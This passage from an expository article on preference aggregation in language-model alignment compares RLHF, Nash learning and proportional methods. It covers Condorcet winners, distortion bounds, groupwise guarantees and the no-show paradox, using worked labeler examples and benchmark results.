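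Huang and colleagues train policies on their model with a self-play method that, in round t, multiplies the reward part of the log-odds by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore uses only the reward part, at double strength, and the cyclic part gains weight later. They expect the policy to learn general quality before finer distinctions, and they prove that the average policy approaches the solution of the final game, in which both multipliers equal 1.

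This schedule could delay finding a Condorcet winner that depends on the cyclic part. If the model learned the split above exactly, the weighted log-odds would favor A over C until the fifteenth round. The experiments compare policies after at most three rounds.

The policies trained this way nevertheless scored higher on general benchmarks. With preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, the full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for self-play with a Bradley–Terry reward and 42.1% for self-play with vectors alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the length of answers, replacing fixed payoffs with the changing schedule raised the result from 43% to 44.75% with the same preference model. When the same preference models were used to train Gemma-2-9B-it, a larger model, the full method reached 52.2% on this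 benchmark, compared with 48.8% with a Bradley–Terry reward and 38.4% before training. With preference models built on Llama-3.1-8B, however, fixed payoffs scored higher than the changing schedule in the second round on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, by 8.42 to 8.14.

GPT-family models judged the answers in all these tests. Huang and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings and found them reliable, but a judge can match people's average quality ratings without representing a divided population. The benchmarks don't measure what share of people prefer each response to the others, so it is unclear whether the gains came from selecting Condorcet winners more often. The more flexible preference model may predict uncontroversial preferences better.

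## Whether the Condorcet winner is the right response to select

For the five labelers, Nash learning and Copeland RLHF select C, and ordinary RLHF selects A. This counts against ordinary RLHF only if C is the better answer. There are good arguments for C, for A, and for a model that sometimes gives one and sometimes the other.

### The case for C and the case for A

If a model always gives A, three of the five labelers would vote to replace it with C, and no majority would then vote to replace C with anything else. C's majority over A also stays the same however often the developers sample B, whereas A's higher average win rate depends on that frequency, which is a poor reason for choosing between A and C. Xiao and colleagues hold that a good rule should meet at least one of three majority requirements, one of which is Condorcet consistency.

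The argument for A is that every labeler ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank C last. If the model switched from A to C, three labelers would get a response they rank one place higher and two would get one they rank two places lower, for a net loss of one place.

That count depends on B, and without B, switching to C would be a net gain. A defender of the average win rate could reply that two labelers prefer even B, a long answer with a mistake, to the short one, so they probably dislike the short one a lot. This inference is reasonable but weak, because it depends on which responses happened to be in the set.

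### How much each labeler cares

The two arguments differ on how strongly each labeler feels, which the rankings don't record. Suppose each labeler assigns every response a utility, from 0 for their least favorite to 1 for their favorite. The two labelers who rank A first give A 1, B 0.8 and C 0. The other three give C 1, B 0 and A some value in between. The table shows the totals for two choices of that value.

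| Value of A to the three who prefer C | Total for A | Total for C | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| **0.1** | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Each labeler's ranking is the same in both rows, but A has the higher total in the first and C in the second. The totals are equal when the three labelers value A at one third. The average win rate treats every step in a ranking as equally large, which amounts to assuming that they value A at 0.5. Majority voting makes no such assumption, but it doesn't account for the two labelers' strong dislike of C.

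*The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently among gambles, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. Summing requires a common scale for different people's utilities. The table uses 0 to 1 for everyone, so a labeler who barely cares counts as much as one who cares a great deal.

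A sum also ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, ranks the first higher. One comparison from each person isn't enough to identify the best response under such a rule, because an indifferent population and one evenly split between strong opposing views both produce 50–50 votes. Under certain assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough.

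### How much average utility each method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang ask how much average utility a training method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))). The parameter β is the same for everyone and determines how reliably people choose the response they value more. If users choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

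A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets half the average utility it could have had.

Noisy choices carry some information about how strong preferences are, because people make more mistakes when they care less. But the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so win rates understate strong preferences. Suppose 18.7% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 81.3% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, every pair of responses splits 50–50. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others has 0.081, but a method that gets only one comparison from each user can only guess which response is the minority's favorite.

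With examples like this one, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 2.34 when β is 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. The table compares this limit with their results for the two methods with unlimited comparisons.

| | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | At least about β for large β, at most the square of the limit | Can grow exponentially with β |
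| **Nash learning** | Equal to the limit | Equal to the limit |

Nash learning does well because its policy gets at least half the votes against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. One inequality then limits how far its average utility can fall below the best. When β is 4.6, this guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. The guarantee also covers the Condorcet winner, if there is one, because unregularized Nash learning always selects it. RLHF selects the response with the highest average win rate, which may lose to the response with the highest average utility. The proof therefore has to compare each of them with the average sampled response, so the same factor applies twice and the guarantee falls to 18% (1/5.5).

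A KL constraint makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues cap the policy's divergence from the reference policy, which they show is equivalent to penalizing it, and compare each method with the best policy under the same cap. Their construction has three responses. With β at 4.6, one version of it is:

- 4% of users value Y at 1 and the other two at 0.
- 96% of users value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0.
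- 99% of the sampled responses are Z, but the reference policy almost never produces Z and gives X and Y equally often.

Y wins 4.9% of its comparisons with Z, and X wins 4.6% of its comparisons with Z. Almost every comparison involving X or Y is against Z, so Y gets a higher reward than X, although users prefer X to Y by 70–30. If the cap is log 2, the policy can give X or Y nearly all the time but can't give Z often. RLHF therefore gives Y, which has an average utility of 0.04, instead of X, which has 0.21. Nash learning's guarantee of 2.34 still holds in such cases because the cap also applies to the opponent policies.

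This example depends on a sampling distribution very different from the reference policy. The two were close for InstructGPT, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two are identical. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

The paper proposes judging training methods by distortion, but it does not propose a new method. Nash learning has the lowest distortion of the methods it studies. The paper leaves open whether a little more information from each user would allow distortion below the lower bound. It also leaves open whether a similar analysis could measure fairness, since high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when users differ.

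### What the worst case leaves out

A worst-case bound holds for every population that fits the model, but a method with a better bound can still do worse on a particular population. In the first row of the utility table, with β at 4.6 and equal sampling, C beats A by 55–45 and B by 60–40, so Nash learning without a KL penalty selects C. RLHF selects A because A has the higher average win rate, 64% to 58%. A also has the higher total utility, so Nash learning loses 14% of the best total despite its better bound.

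In the second row, both methods select C, which has the higher total. But if B makes up more than about 66% of the samples, RLHF switches to A and loses 23%. These two cases are illustrations, and nobody has measured how often each kind occurs among real prompts.

The guarantees also depend on labelers choosing noisily. They weaken without limit as β grows, and the original five labelers, who always follow their rankings, are the limiting case. Older work on distortion also assumes that voters always follow their rankings. In that setting, Borda's rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion, because a compromise that nobody ranks first may be almost worthless to every voter. The best deterministic rule there chooses the option with the most first places, but Gölz and colleagues note that social choice theorists widely disregard this rule. Distortion is therefore better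 evidence about the risks of a method than about which response is right.

An average loss also doesn't show who bears it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies how the preferences of one participant or group affect others, not just the total loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. Their method uses information about users, such as their settings, to serve different groups different mixtures of responses. It gives every group in a chosen list the worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

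They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. For the five labelers, a system that knew who liked short answers could give C to three and A to the other two, so everyone would get their first choice. But the system would need to know something about each user that predicts their preference.

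### Reproducing the spread of preferences

A model can also give different responses at different times. Xiao and colleagues argue that if three of five people prefer one of two responses, a model that always gives it ignores the other two. They think it should give that response 60% of the time. Their preference-matching axiom requires the model to match every pairwise win rate whenever a single distribution can do so, which is possible only if the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

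For other profiles, they propose group preference matching. It divides the labelers into subgroups whose preferences each follow the formula, finds the matching distribution for each subgroup, and averages these distributions, weighted by subgroup size. For the five labelers, this gives C 60% and A 40%, the same as their shares of first-place labels. They prove that RLHF does not always produce the group-matching distribution.

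They also prove that the result doesn't depend on how the labelers are divided, but matching win rates isn't enough to guarantee this. If one labeler ranks X > Y > Z and another ranks Z > Y > X, every pair is tied. Treating them as one group gives each response a probability of one third, while treating them as two groups gives X and Z half each and Y nothing. The claim holds if each subgroup's distribution must also match its members' first choices, in which case the target is always each response's share of first places.

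Social choice theorists call the rule with this target random dictatorship, because it amounts to picking a voter at random and selecting that voter's favorite. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, say its main weakness is that it cannot compromise. If voters have different favorites but all rank the same option second, the rule never selects that option.

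Pairwise win rates alone do not determine what share of labelers rank each response first. If the two labelers with opposite rankings both had X in the middle instead of Y, every pair would still be tied, but their first choices would be Y and Z. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each share. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to its strongest opponent, so its share of first places can't exceed its lowest win rate. Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. For the five labelers, the lowest win rates are 60% for C, 40% for A and 0% for B, so the policy's probabilities exactly match the shares of first places.

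The match is usually only approximate. In the earlier profile, where Y beats both X and Z but only one labeler in five ranks it first, the lowest win rate is 60% for Y and 40% for X and Z. The policy outputs Y 43% of the time and X and Z 29% each. It favors Y, the compromise, more than random dictatorship does, but it still outputs X and Z each at least 71% as often as labelers rank them first.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for proportionality. First, when a population is almost evenly split between two responses, a few changed votes can switch an unregularized RLHF or Nash policy entirely from one to the other. Second, a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under their rule, a group that makes up a share w of the population can never raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2, while the other two methods have no such limit.

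They prove that no rule can be both proportional and Condorcet consistent. With the five labelers, for example, Condorcet consistency requires the model always to give C, but proportionality requires it sometimes to give A. The method has a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality toward the response whose lowest win rate against any other response is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

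Proportionality can lower a policy's win rate. When the researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy won 60% of comparisons with a random film, against 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. It gave every film at least 49% of its share of first places, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some films none of theirs. Proportionality was harder to achieve when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on synthetic color preferences. Even at its most proportional setting, the method gave one color only 9% of its share.

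Proportionality can also leave fewer people satisfied. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer C and 40% prefer A. If the model gives the two responses in those proportions, a randomly chosen labeler gets their first choice 52% of the time, compared with 60% if the model always gives C. A mixture of A and C also cannot have a higher expected total utility than the better of the two. The reasons to mix are fairness to the minority, or caution when nobody knows which response is better.

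### A labeler can do better by not voting

A voting rule satisfies participation if voting never gives a voter a worse result than staying home. In 1988, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four options and enough voters, no Condorcet-consistent voting rule satisfies participation. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) finds that 12 voters are enough.

Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the response with the lowest average win rate, shows how this can happen. Suppose two labelers rank X > Y > Z, four rank Y > Z > X, and five rank Z > X > Y. X has the lowest average, so the rule removes it, and Y then beats Z by 6–5. If two more labelers who rank X > Y > Z join, X's average rises and Y now has the lowest. The rule removes Y, and Z beats X by 9–4. The two new labelers' votes have changed the result from their second choice to their last.

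The average win rate doesn't have this problem if each labeler ranks every response. A new ranking adds more wins to a response than to any response below it, so if it changes the winner, the new labeler prefers the new winner to the old one. With three responses, some Condorcet-consistent rules also avoid the problem.

Choosing at random solves part of the problem. Brandt and colleagues assume that a voter comparing two lotteries prefers the one more likely to give the better outcome when each is drawn once. Under this assumption, maximal lotteries, the target of unregularized Nash learning, satisfy participation. But with at least four options and an odd number of voters, five or more, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting, even if it can choose at random, whereas random dictatorship never does.

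These incentives matter little for paid contractors, who have no obvious reason to stay away or to misreport. They matter more when a developer invites users or the public to influence the model, since some of those people will care about the outcome.

### Which prompts suit which answer

For a question with a correct answer, disagreement among labelers is mostly error, so there is little reason to reproduce it. If 20% of labelers prefer a wrong answer, a proportional model gives that answer 20% of the time. Majority voting suits these prompts best, if most labelers can recognize the right answer. It also suits choices where the model needs one consistent default, such as how formal to be with a user it has no information about. The argument for Condorcet consistency, which Liu and colleagues and Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat as desirable, is strongest in these two cases.

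The case for A is most plausible when a response that suits most people would fail others badly. For example, a short explanation of how to take a medicine may please three readers in five and leave the other two unable to follow it. In such cases, the aim is to raise average utility or protect the worst-off, and the average win rate is only a rough substitute. Asking labelers how much worse one response is than another would be more direct. Halpern and colleagues describe the appeal of broad acceptability but do not endorse Borda's rule.

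Proportionality, which Xiao et al. and Kim et al. support, suits matters of taste and open-ended requests, such as names for a cat or opening lines for a poem. These requests have no wrong answer, and a model that always gives the majority's favorite becomes monotonous. Proportionality also has some appeal for contested political questions, although a user who asks once sees only one view. An answer that describes several views may serve that user better than one chosen at random, but labelers can only choose such an answer if the developers include it among the candidates.
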